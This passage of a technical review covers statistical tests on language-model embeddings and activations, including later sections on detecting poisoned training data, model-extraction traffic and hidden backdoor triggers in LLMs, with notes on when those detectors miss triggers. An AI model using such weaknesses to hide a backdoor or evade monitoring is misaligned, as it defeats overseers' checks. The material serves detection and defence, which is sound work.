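This evidence is compatible with several smooth pieces of different dimension. Bernas and colleagues accept the negative result and assume only that each small neighbourhood of related tokens lies close to one or a few manifolds. The evidence is also compatible with a low dimension overall. *Chaos in reason* (2026) makes a single estimate of dimension for a whole embedding table of about 150,000 tokens, finds it far lower than for random vectors, and concludes that the vocabulary occupies a low-dimensional manifold. The estimate supports the claim of low dimension, but a low average dimension can't show that the shape is smooth at each token.

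The estimates at smaller radii are harder to believe. For GPT-2 their median is 389, which would mean that a 1% increase in radius multiplies the number of neighbours by 48. Starting from 10 neighbours, two such increases would include almost half the vocabulary. For Llemma, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile are all exactly 4,096, the number of coordinates in each vector. That looks like a ceiling in the calculation, and 32,016 points are too few to measure a dimension that high.

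### Do singularities carry through to the output?

Robinson and colleagues give two mathematical replies to the objection that irregular embeddings may not matter because the model's further processing uses context to resolve ambiguous tokens.

The shorter one concerns sequences. They argue that if the space of single tokens is not a manifold, then the spaces of sequences of w − 1 tokens and of w tokens can't both be manifolds, so lengthening the context never removes singularities for good. Their proof uses a lemma that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, Y must be one too. This is false for arbitrary spaces. In 1959 R. H. Bing published a counterexample, a non-manifold whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The lemma does hold for simple singularities such as pinch points, so the error may have little practical effect.

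The other reply is a theorem about outputs. Let d be the dimension of some manifold large enough to contain all the token embeddings, ℓ the number of coordinates in each embedding, w the length of the context in tokens, and m the number of output tokens that an observer collects. If

m > 2wd/ℓ and w ≥ m

then for "generic" transformers, the outputs contain an undistorted copy of the space of input sequences, in the sense that no part of it gets torn or glued to another part. Any singularities in the input space would then appear in the output too.

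The factor of 2 has a geometric explanation. Two curves on a sheet of paper often cross in a way that a small nudge won't undo, but in three dimensions a small nudge is enough to separate them. In general, a small nudge can separate two d-dimensional shapes in a space of more than 2d dimensions. For the same reason, a typical smooth function with more than 2d outputs sends different points of a d-dimensional shape to different places. A context of w tokens has up to wd dimensions, and m output tokens supply mℓ numbers, so mℓ must exceed 2wd.

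For Mistral, w and ℓ are both 4,096, and d, the median dimension at smaller radii, is 48. The formula gives 2 × 4,096 × 48 / 4,096 = 96, so m must be at least 97, well within the limit of 4,096. Pythia also meets the conditions, with 217 tokens needed. GPT-2 and Llemma do not, because GPT-2 would need 1,038 output tokens with a context of 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193 with a context of 4,096. All four models meet the conditions if d is instead the median at larger radii, which is much lower (6 for Mistral).

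The median is a questionable choice for d because the manifold has to contain every token, so d must be at least as large as the highest local dimension in the vocabulary. Mistral would still pass with its upper quartile of 220, which gives m = 441, but it would fail if even a small region had a dimension of 2,048 or more.

*Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) proves the underlying theorem for "generic" functions, meaning those in a *residual* set. Roughly, this means that an arbitrarily small adjustment can turn any smooth function into one for which the theorem holds. It doesn't mean that the theorem probably holds for a given function, since some residual sets of numbers have a probability of zero. The theorem makes it reasonable to expect that a trained transformer preserves the shape of its input space, but it can't guarantee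 this for Mistral.

Singularities could persist without making outputs unstable. Dividing every coordinate by 1,000, for example, preserves every cusp and pinch point but shrinks every change in the input a thousandfold. How much a model's output changes after a small change in a token's vector depends on the model's calculations, which don't use the positions of the other tokens in the vocabulary. Users can't make such small changes anyway, because they can only replace one token with another.

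### The prediction of unstable answers

Robinson and colleagues nevertheless predict in their abstract that, of two prompts with the same meaning, the one containing an irregular token will probably get a less stable response. They did not run any prompts to check this and left it to future experiments. No later study appears to have tested it directly.

Some later papers treat the prediction as established. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) describes language models as unstable near singularities and suggests that this instability is one cause of hallucinations (false answers presented as fact). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) equates irregular tokens with points where a small change in the input can redirect the rest of an answer. *Curved Inference* (2025) is more careful and says that irregularities in the fixed embeddings may or may not persist once a model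 processes them in context.

The poster lists *glitch tokens*, which make models produce erratic output or which models can't repeat correctly, among the things that irregularities might explain. But the usual explanation, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), is that these tokens were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the training text, so the model never learned useful vectors for them. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is in GPT-2's vocabulary but not among its irregular tokens.

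Outputs can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to particular tokens. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) constructs cases in which a model's top two candidates for the next token have nearly equal scores, then changes the input vector by no more than about 10^−8 in each of two directions. Changes this small can reverse which candidate scores higher, and all the text after that token may then differ too.

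A fair test would compare prompts containing irregular tokens with prompts containing regular tokens of similar frequency and ambiguity, and would measure how much the answers vary when someone rewords the rest of the prompt. Without matching for frequency, any difference could easily be due to models handling rare tokens badly.

### Recovering the geometry from outputs

Robinson, Dey and Kushner did test a related claim, that someone without access to a model's weights can learn about the geometry of its token embeddings by prompting it. Their method has four steps:

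1. Clear the context and send the model a fixed prefix followed by a single token.
2. Collect a response of 30 tokens, and repeat the query enough times to estimate probabilities.
3. At each of the 30 positions, record the three highest probabilities. This gives 90 numbers, which serve as new coordinates for the token.
4. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, then estimate local dimensions from the new coordinates.

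They applied it to Llemma, whose real embeddings are public, so they could check the answers. Since only one token varies, the theorem now requires more than 2d numbers in total. They took d to be at most 28, so they needed more than 56 numbers, and they used 90. That limit on d is hard to reconcile with the other paper, which estimates Llemma's dimension as 4,096 at smaller radii and 11 at larger ones.

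The dimensions recovered from the prompts agreed fairly closely with the real embeddings' dimensions at larger radii, which are mostly between 5 and 10, but did not reflect the much higher dimensions at smaller radii. Tokens with unusually low dimensions also got low estimates, although the estimates were noisy and tended towards the median of about 10. Two other ways of recording the probabilities gave similar results in a sample of 100 random tokens and 100 low-dimensional ones.

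This is good evidence that some of the geometry of the embeddings is visible in a model's answers, as expected, since the model computes its answers from those embeddings. The more useful finding is that 90 probabilities per token are enough to recover part of that geometry. Robinson, Dey and Kushner checked only that dimension is preserved, leaving other features such as clusters and holes to future work. They also did not test the prediction that answers to irregular tokens are less stable.

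### Smooth hidden states

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The paper proposes that the activations in each layer lie on a smooth manifold, and examines six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. It reports intrinsic dimensions that are 1 to 3% of the number of coordinates, and curvature "consistent with smooth manifold structure".

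Robinson and colleagues examined token embeddings, while Mabrok studied activations from the first layer onwards. Mabrok calls the earlier result complementary and suggests that the layers organise irregular embeddings into something smooth. But under Mabrok's formal hypothesis, the token embeddings also lie on a smooth manifold. Taken literally, this hypothesis doesn't conflict with the test results, because some smooth surface passes through any finite set of points. It does conflict with them if the surface must also have a large reach.

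Robinson and colleagues treat smoothness as a null hypothesis and look for tokens that violate it, whereas Mabrok looks for results that a smooth manifold would produce. Some of these results would also appear without one. For example, a dimension estimator returns a number for any cloud of points, smooth or not. Mabrok's other main result concerns the share of states in which the top candidate for the next token leads the second by less than a threshold. This share grows almost in proportion to the threshold, as the theory predicts. But it would be roughly proportional to small thresholds whatever the shape of the cloud, as long as the lead varies continuously and is sometimes close to zero.

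Average curvature and dimension could also look normal even if one token in a thousand were irregular, so both papers could be right about most of what they measured. The papers disagree about what the layers do to singularities. Singularities should still exist in the activations after the first layer if transformers preserve them, as the persistence theorem leads one to expect, but not if the layers smooth them out.

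The slope test could help decide between these possibilities. If the prefix is fixed and only the last token varies, GPT-2 produces 50,257 activations at each layer, one for each token in its vocabulary. A researcher could count neighbours among them as in the original test and check whether "Xan" and "chemist" are still irregular after each layer. Naming those two tokens in advance would also avoid most of the multiple-testing problem.

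## Testing whether two sets of inputs are represented differently

The slope test applies to a single set of vectors, but many practical questions involve comparing two. A researcher might want to know whether a model represents honest and deceptive answers differently, or whether this week's user queries differ from last month's. Statisticians call this the *two-sample problem*. Given one sample of vectors from a distribution p and another from a distribution q, the null hypothesis is that p and q are the same.

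The obvious first test compares the two sets' average activations, but it misses differences that leave the averages equal. For example, one set's activations may cluster tightly around a centre while the other's spread widely around the same centre.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, describe a test that can pick up any kind of difference. It uses a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is defined by

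MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

E means the average, x and x′ are two independent draws from the first group, and y and y′ are two from the second. If the groups have the same distribution, two vectors from one group are no more alike on average than two from different groups, so the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the distributions are identical. Other kernels can miss differences. For example, with k(x, y) = x · y, MMD² is the squared distance between the two averages, so it misses any difference that leaves the averages equal.

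A tiny example has one number per input. The first group is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the second is 5, 6, 7, 8. With σ = 2, the kernel is 0.607 for numbers 1 apart, 0.135 for numbers 2 apart, 0.011 for numbers 3 apart and almost zero beyond that. The first group has six pairs, with an average similarity of

(3 × 0.607 + 2 × 0.135 + 0.011) / 6 = 0.35

The second group's average is also 0.35. The 16 pairs across the groups average 0.01, so MMD² is 0.35 + 0.35 − 2 × 0.01, or 0.68.

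The permutation test recomputes MMD² after shuffling which numbers belong to which group. Swapping the 3 and the 5 lowers MMD² to 0.25. Splitting the numbers into 0, 2, 5, 7 and 1, 3, 6, 8 gives −0.38. The estimate can be negative because it leaves out each point's similarity to itself. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight numbers into two labelled groups of four, only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped reach 0.68, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With larger samples, researchers use random shuffles and the formula for permutation p-values given earlier.

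The test also gives some indication of where the groups differ. For any point t, the *witness function* is the average similarity of t to the first group minus its average similarity to the second. It is positive where the first group is denser.

The choice of σ matters because a very large value makes every similarity close to 1 and a very small value makes every similarity close to 0. Researchers often set σ from the median distance between points. The Gaussian kernel also depends on Euclidean distance, so a few outlier coordinates can dominate it. Computation can also be slow, since two groups of 100,000 vectors have about 20 billion pairs. Gretton and colleagues offer a faster version that needs more data for the same power.

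### Training a classifier instead

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label one group 0 and the other 1, shuffle them together, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the groups have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on average. The p-value comes from the same coin-toss calculation used for the probe that got 60 of 100 statements right.

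For a classifier with a true accuracy of ½ + ε, tested on n inputs at a cut-off of α, they derive an approximate power of

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An accuracy of 60% on 100 inputs gives a power of about 64%, close to the exact 62% calculated earlier. An accuracy of 55% on 1,000 inputs gives about 94%.

The main advantage of a classifier test over MMD is that accuracy is easy to interpret. An accuracy of 60% means the classifier assigned 60% of the test inputs to the correct set, while an MMD² of 0.68 means little unless you know the kernel. The disadvantage is that the inputs must be split between training and testing, so using more for training may improve the classifier but leaves fewer for testing it.

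Neither method is always better. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning papers on different topics, using 138 to 394 test papers, their neural classifier detected the difference every time, while MMD did so in 88% to 100% of trials. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, got the opposite result on small samples when they altered images in various ways and tried to detect the change. With 100 images, a classifier succeeded in 21% of cases, compared with 43% for MMD on compressed versions of the images. With 1,000 images, the figures were 51% and 61%.

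### Scoring a single input

Both tests give a verdict on a whole group. To score one input, researchers often use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far its vector x is from the mean μ of a reference group, allowing for the group's covariance matrix Σ:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from the mean after whitening. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same ordinary distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is much more unusual because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together.

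Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to the internal features of image classifiers. They scored each input by its distance to the nearest class, using a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix. For a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, this score separated new photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the network's confidence. Combining several layers and slightly adjusting each input raised the AUROC to 0.99.

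Results on language models are less consistent. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. A detector is trained only on easy Alice questions, then must separate hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were responding only to the name. They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones and tested the detectors on names left out of their training. Detection became harder, or no easier, on all but one data set.

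Their best detector also used unlabelled test data to find directions with excess variance. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. One difficulty is that a distance score rises for any unusual input. In a data set about city populations, the right answer was always "true" for the easy Alice questions and never for the hard ones, so even honest answers to the hard questions differed from the reference group.

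### Shifted and poisoned data

Much of the early work on these methods involved image classifiers. Rabanser and colleagues wanted software to detect when incoming data stopped resembling the training data, a change called *dataset shift*. Their best method ran a separate one-dimensional test on each of the classifier's output probabilities and corrected for the number of tests. Averaged over many kinds of shift, it detected the shift in 47% of cases with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, the rate fell to 25% when the shift affected only a tenth of them.

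Such tests are still in use. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) retrained malware classifiers only when MMD or one of two other detectors detected a shift. The classifiers were about as accurate as those retrained on a fixed schedule, with fewer retrainings.

Another early use was finding poisoned training data. An attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a particular sticker, labelled as speed limits, so that the trained network misreads any stop sign with that sticker. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) looks for the poisoned examples in the network's activations. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) explains that poisoned examples separate from clean ones much more in the activations than in the raw images, because the sticker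 alone is enough to predict the label and training therefore strengthens the network's response to it.

The spectral method takes all examples with one label, centres their activations and finds the direction v in which they vary most. It scores each example by the square of its projection on v and treats the highest-scoring examples as suspicious. Activation clustering instead divides each label's examples into two clusters and treats a small cluster as suspicious.

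A clustering algorithm set to find two clusters will find two even in clean data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) therefore flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the examples. Some false alarms remain, so the evaluation includes data sets with no poisoning.

Early uses of MMD failed to distinguish ordinary inputs from adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) distinguished the two with a better kernel and a more powerful test.

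### Human and AI-generated text

In *Understanding Generative AI Content with Embedding Models*, Vargas, Cannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether human and AI-generated content have the same distribution of embeddings. They collected 200 abstracts from each of five scientific fields, all from 2020 or earlier, and had Llama 2 70B write an abstract for each paper's title. They removed giveaways such as "Sure! Here is the abstract you wanted", then averaged Mistral 7B's final activations over each text.

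A linear classifier separated real from generated abstracts with 99.8% accuracy on the fifth of the data held out for testing. Accuracy was 99.0% on answers to Stack Exchange questions. A classifier that identified which of four sources wrote an answer, humans or one of three language models, was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The two distributions clearly differ, but part of the difference lies in simple differences in wording and length. Among the five-field abstracts, whether a text contained stock words stressing the importance of the research explained 47% of the variation along the direction that best reflected whether the text was real. Generated economics abstracts were also longer on average. Along the corresponding direction for economics abstracts, whether an abstract had fewer than 1,500 characters explained 57% of the variation, and stock words explained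 54%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together.

The embeddings also separated texts that Llama 2 wrote from two different prompts, with 91.7% accuracy. Because changing the prompt alone produces a detectable difference, the main result is hard to interpret as evidence of a general mark of AI writing. Vargas and colleagues found no significant separation between short human and machine translations of United Nations documents. The results also depended on the encoder. Two encoders designed for text embeddings reached only 68.4% on the four-way Stack Exchange task.

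### Windows of traffic

An operator of a language model may care about groups of queries more than single ones. In *model extraction*, someone sends a hosted model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. Each query may look ordinary. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore test windows of 1,500 queries at a time:

1. Convert past queries from ordinary users into vectors with a separate text encoder.
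2. Compute MMD² between many pairs of random batches of these queries, and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile.
3. For each new window, compute the average MMD² between it and 20 batches of past queries. Raise an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

They tried the test on 14 combinations of attacking and ordinary queries. It raised false alarms on only 0.3% of ordinary windows. It caught every window in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% of windows in which a tenth did, and 59.0% of windows in which a twentieth did. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught 70.5% of the windows with a twentieth, but raised false alarms on 14.2% of ordinary windows.

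The detection rates aren't directly comparable because those false-alarm rates differ too much. A 95th-percentile threshold should produce about 5% false alarms. MMD's rate is lower, probably because each window's score averages 20 comparisons, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. On five of the combinations, lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection of the most diluted attacks from 74.4% to 83.6%, with 1.6% false alarms.

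Grouping the queries is essential, because Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.70 on single queries. But MMD caught only 4.8% of 100-query windows in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker.

The past queries also have to be free of attacks. When Liu and colleagues let attacking queries make up 5% of the reference pool, false alarms rose to 62.7%. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) addresses a similar problem for Mahalanobis scores by using estimates of the mean and covariance that a minority of bad points can't distort much.

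An alarm shows only that the traffic has changed. Most of the attack queries came from different sources than the ordinary ones, such as medical templates or Wikipedia text, so a new customer with thousands of Wikipedia passages to summarise might well set off the alarm too.

### Looking for hidden behaviours

Sometimes nobody knows which inputs to put in the second group. For example, a model might behave normally unless a prompt contains an unknown trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai search for such triggers by comparing the suspect model with a clean one (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

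Two models' activations usually differ for many harmless reasons, so the researchers first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt x is the difference that remains at its last token, added up over the layers:

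s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_clean(x), h_suspect(x)))

They also tried Euclidean distance. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects and converted each group's average to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. They had a language model write the prompts without mentioning any trigger to it, although they specified a few groups close to the triggers.

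One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts containing this trigger had a z-score of 204. General prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. These two results are more useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger. In all eight models with implanted triggers, the trigger prompts scored at least 7.

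A score of 2.7 is weaker evidence when it comes from a search through 518 groups. If the scores of harmless groups followed a normal curve, one or two would score that high by chance, but a score of 6.1 would be very unlikely.

The evidence was weaker when the researchers tested behaviour they had not chosen for its known trigger. Prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China scored 5.0 for Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.9 for DeepSeek 7B. Haselhorst and colleagues say that such a score can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, since ordinary training can also change how a model handles sensitive requests.

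The method can also miss hidden behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on common prompts too, the clean model will learn to imitate it and the difference will disappear. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no natural prompts are close to it. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method produces a ranked list for a person to investigate, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

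### Significance is not usefulness

With enough data, a two-sample test will detect differences too small to be of any use. Suppose two groups of 100,000 inputs have the same distribution except that their means differ by 0.02 standard deviations along one direction. The standard error of the difference is √(2/100,000), or 0.0045, so

z = 0.02 / 0.0045 ≈ 4.5

The p-value is about 0.000008. But a classifier that uses this direction to sort single inputs has an AUROC of Φ(0.02/√2), or about 0.506. With the best possible threshold, it is right 50.4% of the time.

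| Shift (standard deviations) | z with 100 inputs per group | z with 100,000 inputs per group | AUROC for single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 0.506 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 45 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 224 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 21 | 671 | 0.983 |

The AUROC depends only on the size of the shift, while z also grows with the square root of the sample size. If a paper reports only a p-value, readers can't tell which row of the table its result matches.

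Tiny shifts can add up across directions, though. If the means differed by 0.02 standard deviations along each of 4,096 independent directions, the total shift would be 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28 standard deviations, and the best linear classifier would have an AUROC of about 0.82. Averaging over many inputs, such as the queries in a window of traffic, can also make a weak signal strong. With a shift of 0.02 standard deviations along a single direction, the average of 22,500 inputs from one group identifies the group with an AUROC of 0.98.

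Even a large, easily detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues tested MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found that the sixes in the training and test sets differ (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The training sixes lean slightly to the right, but when the researchers checked, they found no harm to the classifier. They also divided photographs of objects into two sets by viewing angle. The tests detected the difference, but a classifier trained on one set was just as accurate on the other.

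One proposed way to find out whether a shift in the inputs is harmful is to train a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones. A person then correctly labels the inputs that the classifier most confidently classifies as new, and the researcher checks how often the original model gets them right. This requires far fewer labels than checking all the new data, but it needs someone who knows the right answers.

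Researchers sometimes want to show that two groups differ very little, for instance that a model's inputs after release resemble those in its safety tests. A large p-value from an ordinary two-sample test can't establish this. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops tests whose null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least some chosen amount. A small p-value is then evidence that the difference is below that amount, though the researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter.

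## Testing whether two models represent the same inputs differently

A two-sample test compares one model's vectors for two sets of inputs, so all the vectors have the same coordinates, but two different models have no coordinates in common. One may assign 768 numbers to a document and the other 4,096. Even if the lengths match, the 212th number in one model doesn't correspond to the 212th in the other. Subtracting one model's vector from the other's is therefore meaningless unless someone first trains one model to imitate the other, as Haselhorst and colleagues did in their search for hidden triggers.

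The coordinates of two models' representations may not mean the same thing, so the usual method is to give both models the same inputs and compare how the inputs relate to each other within each model. If an article about oaks is close to one about elms in the first model, but close to one about furniture in the second, the models represent the oak article differently.

### The data-kernel test

Duderstadt and colleagues turn this idea into a p-value for each document. Their procedure has five steps:

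1. Run the same N documents through both models and average each document's activations into a single vector.
2. For each model, link every document to the k documents with which its vector has the largest dot products. This graph is the model's *data kernel*. As a matrix A, it has a 1 wherever two documents are linked and a 0 everywhere else.
3. Place the two matrices, A₁ and A₂, on the diagonal of a matrix twice as large, and put their average, (A₁ + A₂)/2, in the other two corners. Use the leading eigenvectors of this large matrix to give each document two positions in one shared space, one for each model.
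4. Measure the distance between each document's two positions.
5. Compare that distance with the distances that would arise if the two graphs differed only by chance.

Step 3 uses one large matrix for both graphs because a graph determines the positions only up to a rotation. If the two maps were computed separately, one could be rotated relative to the other, and every document would seem to have moved. Computing the maps together aligns them.

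Step 5 needs a model of chance. Duderstadt and colleagues treat each graph as a *random dot product graph*, in which every document i has a hidden position zᵢ and the probability of a link between documents i and j is zᵢ · zⱼ. For example, documents at (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.4) are linked with a probability of 0.30 + 0.12, or 42%. The null hypothesis for a document is that its hidden position is the same in both models. To simulate how far apart its two estimated positions would be under this hypothesis, the researchers estimate all the positions from the first model's graph, draw a new random graph from them, and run steps 3 and 4 on the original graph and the new one. They repeat this many times. This is a *bootstrap*, a method that simulates new data from a fitted model to get comparison values. A document's p-value is the share of simulated distances that are larger than the real one.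 As in a permutation test, adding 1 to both the number of larger distances and the total number of simulated distances would be safer.

The test requires considerable computation. With 10,000 documents, the matrix in step 3 has 20,000 rows and 20,000 columns, and each round of the bootstrap requires decomposing a matrix of that size.

### Removing the plant articles

Duderstadt and colleagues tried the test on a difference they had created. They trained two BERT models from random starting weights on DBpedia14, which contains encyclopedia texts in 14 classes such as plants, animals and educational institutions. One model's training data left out the plant articles, while the other's included all 14 classes, each cut slightly so that both models processed the same number of tokens. The two models had similar losses at the end of training, so a single summary score would have shown little difference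 between them.

The researchers then ran the test on 10,000 documents that neither model had trained on, with k = 64. As expected, plant articles tended to have lower p-values than articles in the other classes. Articles about animals and natural places also had lower p-values than the remaining classes, even though the researchers had not removed any of those from the training data. Duderstadt and colleagues conclude that training on plant articles had also affected the model's representations of related subjects. Comparing the two models only on questions about plants would not have revealed this effect.

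The experiment would be much easier to interpret if it also compared two BERT models trained on identical data from different random starting weights. Such models also end up with somewhat different representations, and the bootstrap doesn't account for this. It only simulates redrawing the links, independently of each other, from one fixed set of positions. Duderstadt and colleagues confirm that the p-values are evenly spread when the null hypothesis is true in that sense, but a retrained model might still produce many low ones. The ordering of the classes is better evidence than any single p-value, since different starting weights would probably affect all 14 classes. But the evidence comes from one pair of models. Training five models with plants and five without would show whether animals and natural places shift every time.

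The same method can give a distance between whole models, based on how far all the documents move together. Duderstadt and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of articles about plants, artists and educational institutions, then drew a map from the distances between every pair. The map roughly reproduced the triangle of mixtures, with the three models trained on a single topic near the corners. Distance from one of these models also predicted how often a classifier built on another model would agree with it (R² above 0.8). Duderstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these results are limited evidence about models that differ in many respects, since the models they tested were small and differed by design in only one.

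### CKA and mutual nearest neighbours

Most researchers want a single number for how similar two models' representations are. The most common is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let X be a matrix with one row per input and one column per coordinate of the first model, and let Y be the same for the second model, both after centring. Then linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is the same as making a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs for each model, and taking the cosine similarity of the two tables. If each model produces only one number per input, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. For example, if three inputs get the values 1, 2 and 3 from one model and 1, 3 and 2 from the other, the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25. Rotating either model's representations,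 or multiplying them all by a constant, leaves CKA unchanged.

*Mutual nearest neighbours*, a simpler measure, compares the lists of each input's k nearest neighbours in the two models. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all inputs. If an input's two lists of ten have three members in common, its share is 0.3. This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are.

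Neither score is zero for unrelated models. With n inputs and two unrelated lists of k neighbours, each neighbour in the first list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being in the second, so the neighbour score averages k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01.

For CKA, take two unrelated Gaussian clouds of n points, each with d independent coordinates of variance 1. XᵀY has d² entries, each with an average square of about n, so the numerator averages about nd². Each of ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖² averages about nd(n + d + 1). Dividing gives a chance level of about

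d / (n + d + 1)

| Inputs | CKA by chance, d = 768 | CKA by chance, d = 4,096 | Neighbour overlap by chance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Two models with 4,096 coordinates can reach a high CKA, 0.80, on 1,000 inputs even if they have nothing in common. This happens because each table of dot products includes every input's product with itself. With 4,096 coordinates, that product is about 4,096, while the product of two different inputs typically has a magnitude of about 64. Both tables therefore have much larger values on the diagonal than elsewhere, which is enough to make them look alike.

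Real activations don't vary equally in every direction, which lowers the chance level. For Gaussian clouds, the formula is roughly the same, with the participation ratio in place of d. If activations with 4,096 coordinates have a participation ratio of 100, the chance level on 1,000 inputs is about 0.09. Some corrected versions of CKA leave out each input's product with itself.

### Do models converge on one representation?

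These chance levels matter for a well-known claim. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that neural networks converge towards one shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they are trained on different data, for different purposes, or on different kinds of input. For their main evidence, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They found that the better a language model was, the more its representations matched those of the vision models in which items were close to each other.

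Better models also tend to be wider and deeper, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that width and depth can each raise similarity scores by themselves. Width raises the chance level of CKA, as in the table, and also inflates the score when the true similarity is above zero. They prove that with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, including in a case where the true value is 0.25.

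Depth affects the similarity score because researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the scores were independent and normally distributed around the chance level, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above chance for the 12-layer models and 3.5 for the 48-layer models. Scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real increase is smaller, but deeper models still tend to score higher even when their representations are no more similar.

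Their correction is a permutation test with one extra step. They shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, then recompute all the layer pairs and record the highest score. After many shuffles, they pool these scores with the real one and take the 95th percentile, τ. The calibrated score is

(real score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the real score is below τ.

A real score of 0.85 with a τ of 0.80 becomes 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. A perfect score stays at 1.

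Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the models seem to match in which items are neighbours but not in how near they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

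The paper describes the trend in CKA as largely gone, which is too strong a description for a correlation of 0.45. The 204 pairs combine only 12 language models with 17 vision models, so they provide much less evidence than 204 independent comparisons would.

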